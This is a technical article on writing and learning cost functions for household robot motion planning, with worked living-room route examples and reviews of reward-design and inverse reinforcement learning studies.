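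That night the robot has to pass a bedroom where someone is sleeping. The direct route takes 10 seconds and crosses 6 metres of tile, while the detour over carpet takes 16 seconds. Because v is 0, the robot takes the direct route and rattles past the bedroom door. Any v above 1 would have sent it over the carpet. The problem would not have shown up in the living room, even over a year of flawless evenings.

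Features that always change together are almost as bad. If every route that comes close to the television comes equally close to the viewer, only the sum of their weights affects the plan. A weight of 2 on the television and 0 on the viewer then works as well as the reverse. But if the viewer turns off the television and moves to a chair in the corner, a robot with those weights will still avoid the television and won't avoid the viewer. Demonstrations can leave a weight undetermined in the same way.

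### How designers go wrong

Most evidence about designers comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. For *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Booth, Knox and colleagues surveyed 24 experts and found that 92% had designed their most recent reward function by trial and error. They then watched 30 people design reward functions this way. All 30 had research experience with reinforcement learning or had taken a course that covered it in depth, and 17 were PhD students.

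The task took place on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The simulated agent could eat only when it wasn't thirsty, and at each step it had a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. The aim was for it to spend as few of its 200 steps hungry as possible. Participants had an hour to choose a learning algorithm, its settings and four rewards, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

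When food and water were in neighbouring corners, 83% of the submitted reward functions were valid, meaning that the best behaviour under them was also the best for the real goal. When food and water were in opposite corners, only 47% were valid. One participant gave the agent 0.5 for each step on which it was hungry but not thirsty. On the smaller of the study's two grids, the walk from water to food takes three steps in the easiest layout, and the agent has about a 73% chance of arriving before it gets thirsty. In the hardest layout, the walk takes nine steps and the chance falls to about 39%, so the agent does better to stay at the water and collect 0.5 a step while it goes hungry.

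The main cause was that most participants (83%) rated how good or bad each state was and turned the ratings into rewards. Only 30% mentioned how rewards add up over time. An engineer who sets each costmap cell by how bad it is, without adding up the values along a route, makes the same mistake.

Booth and colleagues also found that people tuned their reward functions to one algorithm. Twenty-two people tried several reward functions and submitted one that was valid in the easy layouts. Fifteen of them had earlier tried and rejected a different function that did much better with at least one standard algorithm. This tuning probably matters less for Dijkstra's algorithm, which finds the lowest-cost path whatever the costs are, than for a trajectory optimiser, which can get stuck on a mediocre path. The study covered only one toy task, but writing a reward function for a robot in a home should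 be harder.

Published work contains similar errors. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) reviewed 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving and studied ten closely. For nine of these, they could calculate the total reward for a car that crashes halfway to its destination and for a car that stays parked. Seven of the nine reward functions gave the crash the higher total.

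A second check asks how much risk a reward function accepts. Suppose a successful trip scores 10, staying parked 0 and a crash −50. A car that succeeds with probability p is exactly as good as a parked one when

10p − 50(1 − p) = 0

which gives p = 5/6. Under this reward function, driving is worthwhile for any car that crashes on fewer than one trip in six. By this measure, all nine published functions approved of driving that was more dangerous than that of a drunk 16- or 17-year-old in the United States, and the strictest of them allowed about 2,000 times as many crashes. One of the nine came from a racing game, where road standards don't apply, and none was steering cars on public roads as far as the review shows. Designers may also keep the penalty low so that a learning car doesn't get stuck refusing to move. A planner doesn't learn by crashing, so an engineer who writes a planner's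 cost can't give that reason.

Language models now write reward functions too, and their rewards typically far surpass human-written ones on benchmarks. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compared six methods for generating and revising rewards automatically. In most of them, a language model writes the reward as a weighted sum in code. One resulting policy for scratching a patient's itch scored well in simulation but at one point pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3 kilonewtons, about the weight of 300 kg. When a simulated humanoid had to walk or crawl, 9 of 67 learned policies earned over 75% of the benchmark's reward, and two raters judged all nine unnatural.

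Watching the robot on video was also an unreliable check. The raters' judgments of whether it had done a task correlated with the benchmark at 0.78 for simple arm tasks but at only 0.36 for assistance tasks, where contact force matters and is hard to see. These figures are rough because the raters were two of the researchers. An engineer can make up for what is hard to see by printing forces, speeds and distances beside every clip.

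### Treating the written cost as evidence

If a cost is reliable only in the rooms where somebody tuned it, the robot could take that into account. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) proposed in *Inverse Reward Design* that a robot should treat the written reward as evidence about the intended one. In their example of the problem, Alice wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass, and she tunes its reward on maps of dirt and grass. The robot later encounters lava, for which she never chose a weight, and drives through it.

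Inverse reward design works as follows:

1. Plan in the tuning room with the written weights, and record the total of each feature.
2. Take many candidates for the intended weights. For each, calculate how good the recorded behaviour would be if the designer had meant that candidate, compared with the behaviour that other written weights would have produced.
3. Turn the results into a probability for each candidate.
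4. In a new room, draw a sample of candidates and choose the plan whose worst result across the sample is the best.

In symbols, steps 2 and 3 are

P(w | written weights) ∝ P(w) × exp(β × w·φ) / Z(w)

Here w is a candidate, φ holds the recorded feature totals, w·φ is the reward for the recorded behaviour under w, and P(w) is the candidate's prior probability. β represents how good the designer is assumed to be at writing rewards. Z(w) is the sum of the same exponential over all the weights the designer might have written, and it prevents a candidate from scoring highly just because it assigns high reward to every behaviour.

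For the tiles, suppose the candidates for v are 0, 0.5 and 2 seconds per metre, all equally likely at first. Every route in the living room has the same amount of tile, so the robot's behaviour there fits all three equally well and they stay equally likely. Outside the bedroom, they give these costs:

| Route | v = 0 (as written) | v = 0.5 | v = 2 | Average | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiles | 10 | 13 | 22 | 15 | 22 |
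| Carpet | 16 | 16 | 16 | 16 | 16 |

A robot that follows the written cost and one that minimises the average cost both go over the tiles. Only the robot that plans for the worst case goes over the carpet. Averaging discards the uncertainty, because minimising the average of several weighted sums is the same as planning with the average weights.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method on simulated maps. The tuning maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps included 5% lava. The cautious robot avoided the lava far more reliably than one that took the written reward literally. It also did better when two sensors agreed on every tuning map but disagreed about lava. In a harder version, the robot had 50 raw sensor readings instead of a feature for lava. It still mostly avoided the lava when the reward was a weighted sum of the readings. It did worse when a classifier first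 sorted each cell into dirt, grass or target, because the robot then had to find weights on the raw readings that matched behaviour planned on the sorted cells, and estimate how uncertain those weights were. The researchers supplied the rewards themselves, so the experiment doesn't show how the method handles the mistakes that real designers make. However, the fall from 83% to 47% in the grid study suggests that the method's starting assumption is sound.

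The method needs a lot of computing because Z(w) covers every reward the designer might have written, and each one requires solving a planning problem to see what the robot would have done. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues approximate Z(w) with a sample of those rewards, but they still call planning the bottleneck.

The method is also too cautious. The robot avoids lava because lava is unfamiliar, and it would avoid an unexpected pot of gold for the same reason. In a home, it might refuse to use a new ramp. A robot that asked about the ramp would be more useful, and the researchers expected the method to be best used for prompting such questions.

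The worst case also depends on where the engineer sets zero. If the noise term measures tile relative to the 6 metres on the direct route, that route costs 10 under every candidate and the carpet route costs 16 − 6v, which is 16 at worst. The cautious robot then goes back to the tiles, even though each candidate still ranks the two routes as before. Among the reference points they tried, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues got the best results with the average features from the tuning map, but they expected the right choice to depend on the situation.

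Finally, the candidates must include something close to what the designer meant. If the cost has no feature that reflects noise, even indirectly, no distribution over its weights will keep the robot quiet.

### Writing one cost per room

A change to the cost that fixes the robot's behaviour in one room can spoil it in another. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan, 2018) describes a method in which people write a separate reward for each environment and the robot combines them. In the living room, any w above 1 produces the quiet route B. Suppose that in the study a quiet route takes 3 seconds longer and saves 2 points of disturbance, and the person working there prefers the quick one. Any w below 1.5 produces the quick route. An engineer who handles the rooms separately might write 5 for the living room and 0.2 for the study. The robot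 looks for weights under which the behaviour in both rooms was good, rather than averaging the two numbers, and finds them between 1 and 1.5.

The method uses the calculation from inverse reward design and multiplies together the evidence from each room. The robot then plans with the average of the resulting distribution, so it does not become more cautious.

Ratner and colleagues tested this online in two domains, where participants set the weights with sliders. In the first, 30 people set rewards for five grid maps with different terrains, either one map at a time or all together. In the second, 60 people did the same for a simulated seven-joint arm moving near a person, a vase and a table. The researchers measured regret in new environments, which is how far the robot's path fell short of the best one under the intended reward. Averaged over the two studies, working one environment at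 a time took 51.4% less time, led to 69.8% less regret and scored 84.6% higher for ease of use. Regret remained lower even when the researchers also applied inverse reward design to the single reward written for all environments, so the benefit of dividing up the work did not come from inverse reward design alone.

Three follow-up studies on grids, with 80 people each, found limits to the benefit of separate design. It did better when each map contained three or four of the five terrains. With only two per map, the trade-offs were easy either way, and with all five, each map was as hard as the whole problem. Separate design saved significant time with five maps but not with three, seven or nine, though it still gave less regret and people still found it easier.

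The participants saw the path they were supposed to produce, but a household first has to work out what it wants, which may take longer than moving the sliders. The method also can't recover a weight for something that never varied in any of the rooms, so the choice of rooms matters as much as how the rewards are written.

### A test routine

An engineer can do most of the following in simulation, with a few evenings of other people's time.

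**Vary one feature at a time.** Begin by listing the range of each feature over the rooms used for tuning. A feature with no range has an untested weight. Then take one room, change a single feature of the chosen route, and note when the robot switches. For route B in the living room, with w at 1.5 and v at 0, the result is:

| Feature of route B | Value now | Robot switches to another route |
|---|---|---|
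| Time | 20 s | above 23 s |
| Disturbance | 2 points | above 4 points |
| Tile crossed | 2 m | never |

People can judge the first two limits, and "never" means that the planner would accept 50 metres of tile to save a second. Where two features have always changed together, the engineer can build a room that separates them, such as one with the viewer far from the television. A plan in which the robot stays in the kitchen is also worth including, as a counterpart to the parked car. If the cost function ranks a trip that ends with the robot hitting someone's shins above staying put, the engineer can tell that it is wrong without a user study.

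**One test is to search for rooms where a small change in a weight alters the plan.** The tester generates rooms by moving furniture, people and goals at random. They plan in each room with the current weights, plan again with each weight 25% higher and 25% lower, and keep the rooms where the route changes. If a quiet route takes 6 seconds longer and saves 4 points, the two routes tie at w = 1.5, so that room is worth having a person review. A percentage change leaves a weight of zero at zero, so the tester tries a plausible positive value instead. Setting v to 2, for example, immediately turns up the bedroom corridor.

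*Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021) describes a program that automates a more elaborate search. The program keeps a probability distribution over the rewards the designer might intend, and proposes the environment in which the designer's next answer should narrow that distribution most. Fourteen robotics experts used it to design rewards for a simulated car changing lanes. Their rewards led to fewer violations, such as collisions and leaving the road, than rewards designed on random or deliberately crowded scenes. Some of the most useful scenes looked easy, including a nearly empty road with two other cars. Others produced near misses that broke none of the seven rules the researchers used for scoring, so a search only for broken rules would not have found them.

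With 500 candidate rewards and 100 candidate rooms, that search needs 50,000 plans for each proposal, which takes about 83 minutes at a tenth of a second per plan. The 25% test needs only two extra plans per weight in each room.

Each answer also narrows the range of possible weights. Somebody who prefers the quick route in the room where the routes tie at w = 1.5 has ruled out every w above 1.5. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (2026) likewise treats fitting weights as shrinking a region of acceptable weights with each preference. If no weights remain, the answers conflict or the cost has the wrong form.

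If a cost function lacks a feature, changing the weights will never make the robot respond to that feature, so a search over weights cannot reveal the omission. People therefore also need to see some randomly chosen rooms, including ones where every weight setting gives the same route.

**An engineer can show people the rejected plan and the trade-off that decided it.** People who question a plan usually want to know why the robot did one thing rather than another, according to the studies cited in *Causal-based approaches to explain and learn from self-extension* (2026). To answer, the engineer adds the person's alternative to the planning problem as a constraint and runs the planner again. If the viewer asks why the robot didn't cross the edge of the picture, the constrained planner returns route C, and the display can read, "Behind the sofa takes 3 seconds longer and causes 4 points less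 disturbance. One point currently counts as 1.5 seconds."

Recent tools produce parts of this. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) describes a web interface that compares the duration and length of a plan with those of the user's alternative. *Ontological foundations for contrastive explanatory narration of robot plans* (2025) covers more kinds of difference, including which plan is safer or closer to people's preferences, and generates an account of them. For a household robot, the comparison has to include every term in the cost function, because showing only duration and length would make route B look like a mistake.

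Showing the route without the numbers can mislead people. In *Evaluating Critical Points in Trajectories*, Li, Scalise and colleagues (2017) showed 90 people a robot's paths across maps of grass and rock, and asked them to infer its preferences and draw its path on a new map. People did better when the path had more turns, and worse when the robot crossed its less preferred terrain because the way round was too long. The household has to judge such compromises, so the trade-off should be stated in words.

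The engineer can tell from the reply what to repair. "The baby sleeps behind that wall" points to a missing feature. "I'd rather have the water 3 seconds sooner" would require a different formula, such as the weighted maximum, because lowering w enough to change the route would send the robot along route A, straight past the screen.

A designer can test a cost by comparing how it ranks plans with how people rank them. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, propose the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient to measure this agreement. Without ties, it is the number of pairs of plans that the person and the reward rank the same way, minus the number they rank oppositely, divided by the total number of pairs. It runs from −1 to 1. If the household ranks the routes C, B, A, the weighted sum at w = 1.5 ranks them B, C, A and scores (2 − 1)/3, or 0.33.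 No other w gives the weighted sum a higher score. The weighted maximum at w = 2.2 ranks the routes in the household's order and scores 1.

In a small study, 11 practitioners chose between reward functions for the same food-and-water task, and access to the coefficient raised their rate of successful choices by 41%. However, a high score covers only the plans that people ranked. If all of those plans cross the same two metres of tile, the score will be perfect even with v at 0.

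An engineer who adjusts the weights until the plans look right in every test room has tuned the cost to those rooms, so the final check needs rooms that were not used for tuning. If people object to none of the plans in 300 such rooms, the true rate of objectionable plans is probably below 1%, provided the rooms resemble the ones where the robot will work.

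## Learning a cost function from demonstrations

An engineer can also start from what people do, without writing any weight down first. If the people in the living room carry their own water behind the sofa to stay out of the viewer's way, they reveal something about w, though nobody has asked them for a number. Inverse reinforcement learning works backwards from such behaviour to a cost function that would explain it:

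1. Record demonstrations, for instance by logging the routes people walk or by guiding a robot arm by hand.
2. Choose the features and add up their totals for each demonstration.
3. Assume how a person's choices relate to cost. They might always take the lowest-cost route, or only usually.
4. Fit weights under which the demonstrations look like sensible choices.
5. Plan with those weights.
6. Compare the plans with demonstrations that the fit didn't use, and return to step 2 if they differ too much.

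The main versions of the method differ mostly in steps 3 and 4.

### Many weights explain one route

Suppose someone takes route B (20 seconds, 2 points of disturbance) when they could have taken A (12 seconds, 10 points) or C (17 seconds, 6 points). If they were minimising time + w × disturbance, w must be at least 1, but the demonstration fits a w of 1.1, 5 or 1,000 equally well. If the weight on time can vary too, both weights could be zero, since every route then has a cost of zero and B ties with the others.

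Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, treated this ambiguity as the key issue. They studied policies, which are rules that give an action for every state. An observed action a* is optimal in state s if, for every other action a,

Σ P(s′ | s, a*) × V(s′) ≥ Σ P(s′ | s, a) × V(s′)

Here P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a leads to state s′, and V(s′) is the total reward the person would collect from s′ onwards under the same policy. Each sum runs over all states s′. A reward of zero everywhere makes both sides zero, so it is consistent with any behaviour.

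To choose among the rewards that fit, Ng and Russell looked for one that makes the observed actions beat the next-best actions by as much as possible:

maximise Σ [Q(s, a*) − the highest Q(s, a) among the other actions] − λ × Σ |R(s)|

Q(s, a) is the total reward for taking action a in state s and then following the policy, R(s) is the reward for state s, and λ sets the strength of the penalty on large rewards. Standard software can solve this optimization problem quickly.

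The tie-breaking rule strongly affects the answer. If we apply the same idea to whole routes, with nonnegative weights on time and disturbance that add up to 1, Route B's lead over the next-best route is largest when disturbance has all the weight. The routes then cost 10, 6 and 2, so B leads by 4. From one trip, the robot concludes that the person doesn't care how long the water takes, though the person never showed this. More information can help. *Masked IRL* (2025) combines demonstrations with language, using a language model to narrow down the possible rewards.

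### Matching the demonstrator's totals

Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found a way to perform well without knowing the right weights. If the reward is a weighted sum, the expected reward of a policy π depends only on its expected feature totals:

μ(π) = expected value of φ(s₀) + γφ(s₁) + γ²φ(s₂) + …

Here φ(s) lists the features of a state, and γ is a number below 1 that makes later steps count less. The expected reward is w·μ(π). If the robot's totals are within a distance ε of the expert's, its reward is within ε of the expert's for every weight vector w of length 1 or less, including the expert's own. A robot that also takes 20 seconds and causes 2 points of disturbance earns the same reward as the person who chose route B, whatever that person's w is.

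The algorithm builds up a collection of policies:

1. Start with any policy and calculate its feature totals.
2. Find the weights under which the expert beats every policy in the collection by the widest margin.
3. Stop if that margin is at most ε.
4. Otherwise, compute the best policy for those weights, add it to the collection and return to step 2.

The designer can inspect the collection and pick a policy, or the robot can choose one at random at the start of each trip. For example, if a person alternates evenly between routes A and B, a robot that chooses between them with equal probability matches the person's average time and disturbance.

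Abbeel and Ng tried this in a driving simulator, where one of them demonstrated five styles for two minutes each. The program reproduced the character of every style, and the weights mostly made sense. A collision had a reward of −0.077 in the "nice" style, which put avoiding collisions first, and +0.234 in the "nasty" style, which meant hitting as many cars as possible.

The guarantee covers only the robot's behaviour, so somebody reading values off the learned weights could still go wrong. The nice driver preferred the middle lane to the left lane, but the learned weights on the two lanes were 0.0078 and 0.0077, which would suggest near indifference.

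### Making the demonstrated path win by a margin

Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich (2006), in *Maximum Margin Planning*, wanted to replace the hand-tuning of costmaps for outdoor robots, which they described as "simultaneously tweaking a large set of knobs". Their method looks for small weights that satisfy this condition for every other path:

cost of the teacher's path ≤ cost of the other path − loss of the other path + slack

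The loss measures how far a path departs from the teacher's, for instance by counting the cells on it that the teacher didn't visit. The more a path differs, the more its cost must exceed that of the teacher's path. The slack allows for imperfect demonstrations, but the method penalises its use.

In the living-room example, suppose the weight on time stays at 1, the slack is zero, and route B must cost at least 4 less than A and at least 2 less than C. The smallest w that meets these margins is 1.5, which gives costs of 27 for A, 23 for B and 26 for C. This replaces the range "at least 1" with a single value, but that value depends on the margins. If B had to cost at least 8 less than A, w would be 2.

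A real map has far too many paths to check one by one, so the method uses the planner to find the path that competes most strongly with the teacher's. In each round, the program lowers the cost of the cells off the teacher's path and runs A*. It then compares the feature totals of the two paths, raising the weight of any feature that the planner's path has more of and lowering the weight of any feature that the teacher's path has more of. Because A* needs positive costs, the program can reset any negative weight to zero. *Maximum Margin Planning (MMP)*, a project page by Ratliff, Bagnell and colleagues, explains that the approach suits any planner that minimises a cost over paths, including Dijkstra's algorithm.

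In one experiment, Ratliff and colleagues took features from the colours of a satellite image and trained a planner on a single example path that followed a road. The planner then kept to roads in a part of the map it hadn't been trained on. When they instead trained it on one path that stayed among trees, it planned routes through the trees. The map and the features were the same both times, so the difference in the learned costs came from the demonstrator.

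### Treating a route as a noisy choice

People don't always take their lowest-cost route. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, allowed for this and also removed an ambiguity in feature matching. If a person alternates between A and B, a robot that always took a fourth route with exactly their average totals would match them as well as the coin-tossing robot does. Ziebart and colleagues choose the probabilities that match the averages while favouring no route more than the match requires. In terms of cost, the result is

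P(route) = exp(−cost of the route) / Z

where Z is the sum of the same exponential over all available routes. Routes with equal costs are equally likely, and each extra unit of cost divides a route's probability by about 2.7.

To fit the weights, the program compares the average feature totals in the demonstrations with those the model predicts. If the model predicts more disturbance than people caused, the program raises the disturbance weight w. When each action has only one possible outcome, the program cannot get stuck at a false optimum.

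For the living room, the exponential becomes exp(−β × cost), where the sharpness β measures how reliably people choose the lower cost. Suppose β is 0.5 and somebody takes route B nine times and route A once. The ten trips average 2.8 points of disturbance, and the model predicts that average when w is about 1.75. If they take B all ten times, no finite value of w fits best, because raising w always makes B a little more likely. The designer then has to add a penalty on large weights or a prior belief about w.

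Ziebart and colleagues applied their method to 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, whose GPS records covered more than 100,000 miles. The model described each route by 22 features, such as the miles on each type of road and the number of left turns. The researchers converted the learned weights into seconds, which lets anyone judge how the model trades one feature against another. For example, each additional road segment counted as 1.4 seconds, whatever its length, so the model slightly disfavoured routes made up of many short streets.

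### A worked inference

The exponential rule can also give a probability for each possible weight. Ramachandran and Amir (2007) introduced this approach, which combines prior knowledge about the reward with evidence from a person's actions. In a simple version for the living room, w is either 0.5 or 2, both equally likely at first, and the sharpness is 0.5.

| | Route A | Route C | Route B |
|---|---|---|---|
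| Cost if w = 0.5 | 17 | 20 | 21 |
| Probability if w = 0.5 | 0.74 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| Cost if w = 2 | 32 | 29 | 24 |
| Probability if w = 2 | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.91 |

The person takes route B. Because the two candidates started out equally likely, the probability of w = 2 is now

0.91 / (0.91 + 0.10) ≈ 0.90

One trip has taken the robot from no opinion to 90% confidence, but much of that confidence comes from the assumed sharpness:

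| Assumed sharpness | P(B) if w = 0.5 | P(B) if w = 2 | Probability of w = 2 after one trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 50% |
| 0.1 | 0.28 | 0.49 | 64% |
| 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.91 | 90% |
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.99 | 98% |

At a sharpness of 0, the robot treats people's choices as random and learns nothing from them. At 0.1, it needs to see four independent trips along route B to become as confident as it would after one trip at 0.5. If an engineer sets the sharpness too high, the robot will draw conclusions about what people want from too little evidence.

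One contrary choice can also outweigh the first. If the person takes B and then A, the probability of w = 2 drops to 17% at a sharpness of 0.5. Under w = 2, taking A is a mistake of 8 seconds, while under w = 0.5, taking B is a mistake of only 4, so the model assigns a higher probability to w = 0.5. The film may have ended before the second trip, but the model has no feature for that.

### What the designer still writes by hand

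Learning the weights leaves the designer with three other choices, each of which can change what the robot concludes about a person.

The program has to account for every demonstration using only the features it has. If somebody walks behind the sofa to check on the cat, a program whose only features are time and disturbance will treat the detour as consideration for the viewer. Ziebart and colleagues had no features for the time of day or the weather, and suggested adding them to explain why drivers avoid a particular road only at rush hour. A program can also learn its features from data, as in the work of Dennler and colleagues, but a household may find learned features harder to discuss than "distance from the television".

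The designer sets the sharpness and also assumes a form for the cost. Suppose a person always takes route C, the compromise that no weighted sum with a positive w selects. At a sharpness of 0.5, the best-fitting w is 1, and the model then gives C a probability of only 23%, against 38% each for A and B. If both weights may be negative, the program can fit these choices much better, but with weights that imply the person enjoys long trips and likes disturbing people. With a cost of −1 per second and −1 per point, C has the lowest total, at −23 against −22 for each of the others. A designer can rule this out by requiring positive weights. Ratliff and colleagues also suggest building in other knowledge, such as a rule that one kind of ground must cost at least twice as much as another.

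A choice reveals a preference only relative to the alternatives the person had. If the designer leaves route A off the list of alternatives, the trip along B raises the probability of w = 2 to only 71% instead of 90%. If the list contains three nearly identical versions of A, the probability rises to 96%. Ziebart and colleagues compared the taxi routes with a limited set of "reasonably good paths", mainly to speed up computation. They also showed that the probabilities depend on whether a model compares whole routes or one turn at a time. In their example, three equally good routes lead to a destination, and two of them share a first turn. Their model compares whole routes and gives each a probability of one third, while a turn-by-turn model gives one half to the route with its own first turn and one quarter to each of the others.

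Somebody also has to decide whose behaviour to record. A person who carries water past the television shows how much they are willing to disturb the viewer, which may differ from how much the viewer will tolerate.

Newer methods learn from other kinds of behaviour, and they need similar assumptions. *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (Wang and Fitzgerald, 2026) uses 876 corrections that 120 people made to a robot's movements. The researchers assume that the corrected motion is better than the planned one. Their program also learns from when the person steps in, which requires them to assume how the person's opinion of the robot's behaviour changed up to that point. In one version, that opinion gets steadily worse until the person intervenes, and in another it improves first and then gets worse.

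The comparison after the intervention was particularly useful for working out the person's goal, and the lead-up was useful for predicting when people would intervene. Using both worked well for both tasks, even with people whose corrections the program hadn't seen. But the learned value function isn't a weighted sum, so an auditor can't get an exchange rate by dividing one weight by another. They would have to feed it pairs of motions and compare the results.

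### Copying the actions instead

A robot can also learn from demonstrations without a cost function. *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (2026) distinguishes imitation learning, which replicates the demonstrated behaviour, from using demonstrations to infer a reward. The simplest form of imitation learning treats each moment of a demonstration as an example of what to do in that state. The designer doesn't have to list the alternatives or model how people choose among them, and the robot doesn't need a planner.

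The result is a rule that turns situations into actions. The rule may well contain a trade-off between time and disturbance, but nobody can find a weight w in it, state its units or lower it when the household's preferences change. To learn how the robot would treat a viewer in a new room, the engineer has to watch it there.

Copying can also go wrong over long routes. Ratliff and colleagues trained a program to predict the teacher's next step on a map. It was right 70% to 85% of the time, but its routes matched the teacher's poorly. Even at 85%, the chance of getting 20 steps in a row right is about 4% if the errors are independent, and after a wrong step the robot may be somewhere the teacher never went. Abbeel and Ng's simplest copying program, tested on a large grid, moved at random in any cell where it had never seen the expert. Their own method, which could plan a way back from an unfamiliar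 cell, needed far fewer demonstrations to approach the expert's performance.

### Teaching an arm by hand

Avaei, van der Spaa and colleagues (2023), in *An Incremental Inverse Reinforcement Learning Approach for Motion Planning*, taught a seven-joint arm how people wanted it to carry tomatoes past an obstacle. The arm supported its own weight, so that a person could take hold of it and move it along the path they preferred. The program learned weights on four kinds of feature:

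- height above the table
- closeness to the obstacle
- the side on which the arm passes the obstacle
- speed, in nine overlapping bands, measured separately near the obstacle and farther away

After each demonstration, the program compares the person's motion with the robot's last plan. Written for costs, the update is

new weight = old weight + α × (robot's feature total − person's feature total)

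where α sets how fast the program learns. Suppose the closeness total is 30 for the robot's path and 10 for the person's. With α = 0.1, the weight on closeness rises by 2, and the next plan keeps farther away. If a person repeatedly goes closer than the robot did, the weight can become negative, and the arm then seeks out the obstacle.

The robot chooses its path first and then its timing. Avaei and colleagues considered optimising both together but found that the features interfered with each other. A preference for high speed produced longer paths, and a preference for a particular region made the arm linger there, because it collected the reward at every time step it spent in that region.

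In the user study, 14 people taught the arm. In the first experiment, Avaei and colleagues let people choose their own preferences. Most wanted a constant medium speed, but at least one wanted the arm to slow down near the obstacle and at least one wanted it to speed up there. Researchers often tell participants what to prefer instead, so that they can check whether the robot learned it. In *CRED* (2026), for example, 25 people chose between pairs of robot motions after reading instructions that defined the correct reward.

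People spent an average of 16.5 seconds guiding the arm before they were satisfied. Most needed only one path demonstration, and the arm then applied their preferences to two further tasks with different start, goal or obstacle positions. One participant, who was strict about height, gave feedback three times on the first task.

In a second experiment, everyone taught the same three path preferences: pass on the near side, stay far from the obstacle and keep high. On average, the learned paths strayed from people's own demonstrations by 14% to 20% of the distance from start to goal, depending on the task. Paths the researchers designed to break one of the preferences strayed by 23% to 39%, and people rated them lower.

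This is good evidence that people can teach path preferences quickly, but there is less evidence for speed preferences. The full speed optimisation could take three minutes, so the first experiment used a simplified version that picked one speed from a single demonstration, and the second experiment left speed out.

Avaei and colleagues tested the full method in simulation against a program that copies the shape and timing of a demonstrated motion. Both learned from one demonstration that passed close to the obstacle on the near side and slowed down there. The copying program reproduced the slowdown well in the original layout. In nine new layouts, only the method with learned preferences slowed down near the obstacle, and it passed on the near side every time. It needed up to two minutes to plan, while the copying program responded instantly.

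In that simulation, the imagined user kept to the near side to avoid a wall on the far side that the robot didn't know about. The program had no feature for the wall, so it learned a general preference for the near side. That works as long as the wall is there, but in a room without one the arm would still keep to the near side.

Even in this system, engineers wrote the cost terms for path length, collisions and a low default speed, and tuned their weights by hand. The planner balances these terms against the learned ones. A strong learned preference for staying close to an object can outweigh the collision term, so the lowest-cost path briefly hits the object. Avaei and colleagues report that raising the collision weight only partly solves this, because beyond a certain point it interferes with the preferences people have taught.

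## How learned costs compare with hand-written ones

Most learned costs, including the one for the arm that carried tomatoes, are partly hand-written, because an engineer writes the features and a program fits the weights. An engineer can also write both by hand, or fit a neural network, a formula with so many adjustable numbers that it can work on the raw motion without named features.

### Hand-designed features against a neural network

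Few experiments compare these options on the same job. Zhou and Dragan (2018), in *Cost Functions for Robot Motion Style*, did so for a robot arm that had to look happy, sad or hesitant while it carried, placed or handed over an object. Their planner minimised

style cost + λ × cost of a plain, smooth motion

where λ sets how much the ordinary motion counts. They built the style cost in two ways. For the hand-designed version, they studied recordings of an actress doing everyday tasks. She dipped her head when she acted sad and reached farther out when she acted happy, so they gave the arm features for the height, reach and tilt of its hand. For the hesitant style they added the speed of each of the nine stretches of the motion, which made 12 features. The other version was a neural network with more than 1,300 numbers to fit.

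Both versions learned from choices between two motions. A person picked the one that looked sadder, for example, and a program adjusted the weights to make that choice more likely. Each cost was trained on only 16 such choices for the happy and sad styles and 15 for the hesitant one.

In online studies, 60 people then rated the motions and 30 others ranked them. Motions from both learned costs expressed the styles much better than plain smooth motion did, and the two did not differ significantly. When people had to pick the most expressive motion, they more often chose the one made with hand-designed features for happy and sad, and the one made with the network for hesitant.

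The hesitant motions are only weak evidence that a network captures what an engineer can't describe. With the hand-designed features, the arm started quickly and slowed down near the goal, while with the network it started slowly and then sped up. But the hand-designed cost had a separate weight for the speed of each stretch of the motion, so it could have produced a slow start too. It learned its timing from only 15 answers, so chance may have contributed to the difference.

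The experiment also included no style cost with weights chosen by an engineer, because the plain cost had no style terms. The experiment shows that a cost needs some term for what people want, but it didn't test whether a program sets the weight on that term better than a careful engineer would.

The two learned costs, a weighted sum of three features and a neural network, differ most in how easily somebody can read them. In the weighted sum, the weights for the happy style were 0.03 on reach, −0.79 on height and 0.38 on tilt. Because the weight on height is negative, the arm moves high, and it will accept about two units of tilt to gain one unit of height. The actress had reached farther out when she was happy, but the weight on reach is close to zero and slightly discourages reaching. Zhou and Dragan could notice this mismatch by looking at the three weights, but the network has no such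 list to check.

Fitting so many numbers to 16 answers worked partly because Zhou and Dragan supplied some knowledge by hand. They assumed that rotating a whole motion about the robot's vertical axis doesn't change its style, so each answer gave them many training examples. This helped keep the network from overfitting to particular start and goal positions. The test tasks used new start and goal positions, but a different house would be a harder test, and Zhou and Dragan warn that a network may generalise less well than an expertly designed cost.

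For a home robot, this evidence favours using features that people can name, with weights fitted to people's choices. A neural network is worth trying for qualities that people recognise but struggle to describe, as long as somebody tests it in rooms very different from those it was trained in.

### Demonstrations that leave something out

A cost function fitted to demonstrations reproduces their faults. Participants in a study by Hertel and colleagues demonstrated rougher motions than they wanted, so a robot that fitted those motions closely would learn too small a weight on smoothness.

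A mismatch can also come from how the feature is defined. In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) asked 12 people to guide a robot arm so that a cup stayed close to the table. The robot's feature added up the cup's height along the whole motion, so the lowest-cost motion dropped straight to the table and then skimmed along it. Most people lowered the cup gradually. Measured by that feature, they seemed rather careless about height, and one demonstration wasn't enough to establish what they wanted, although all 12 together were.

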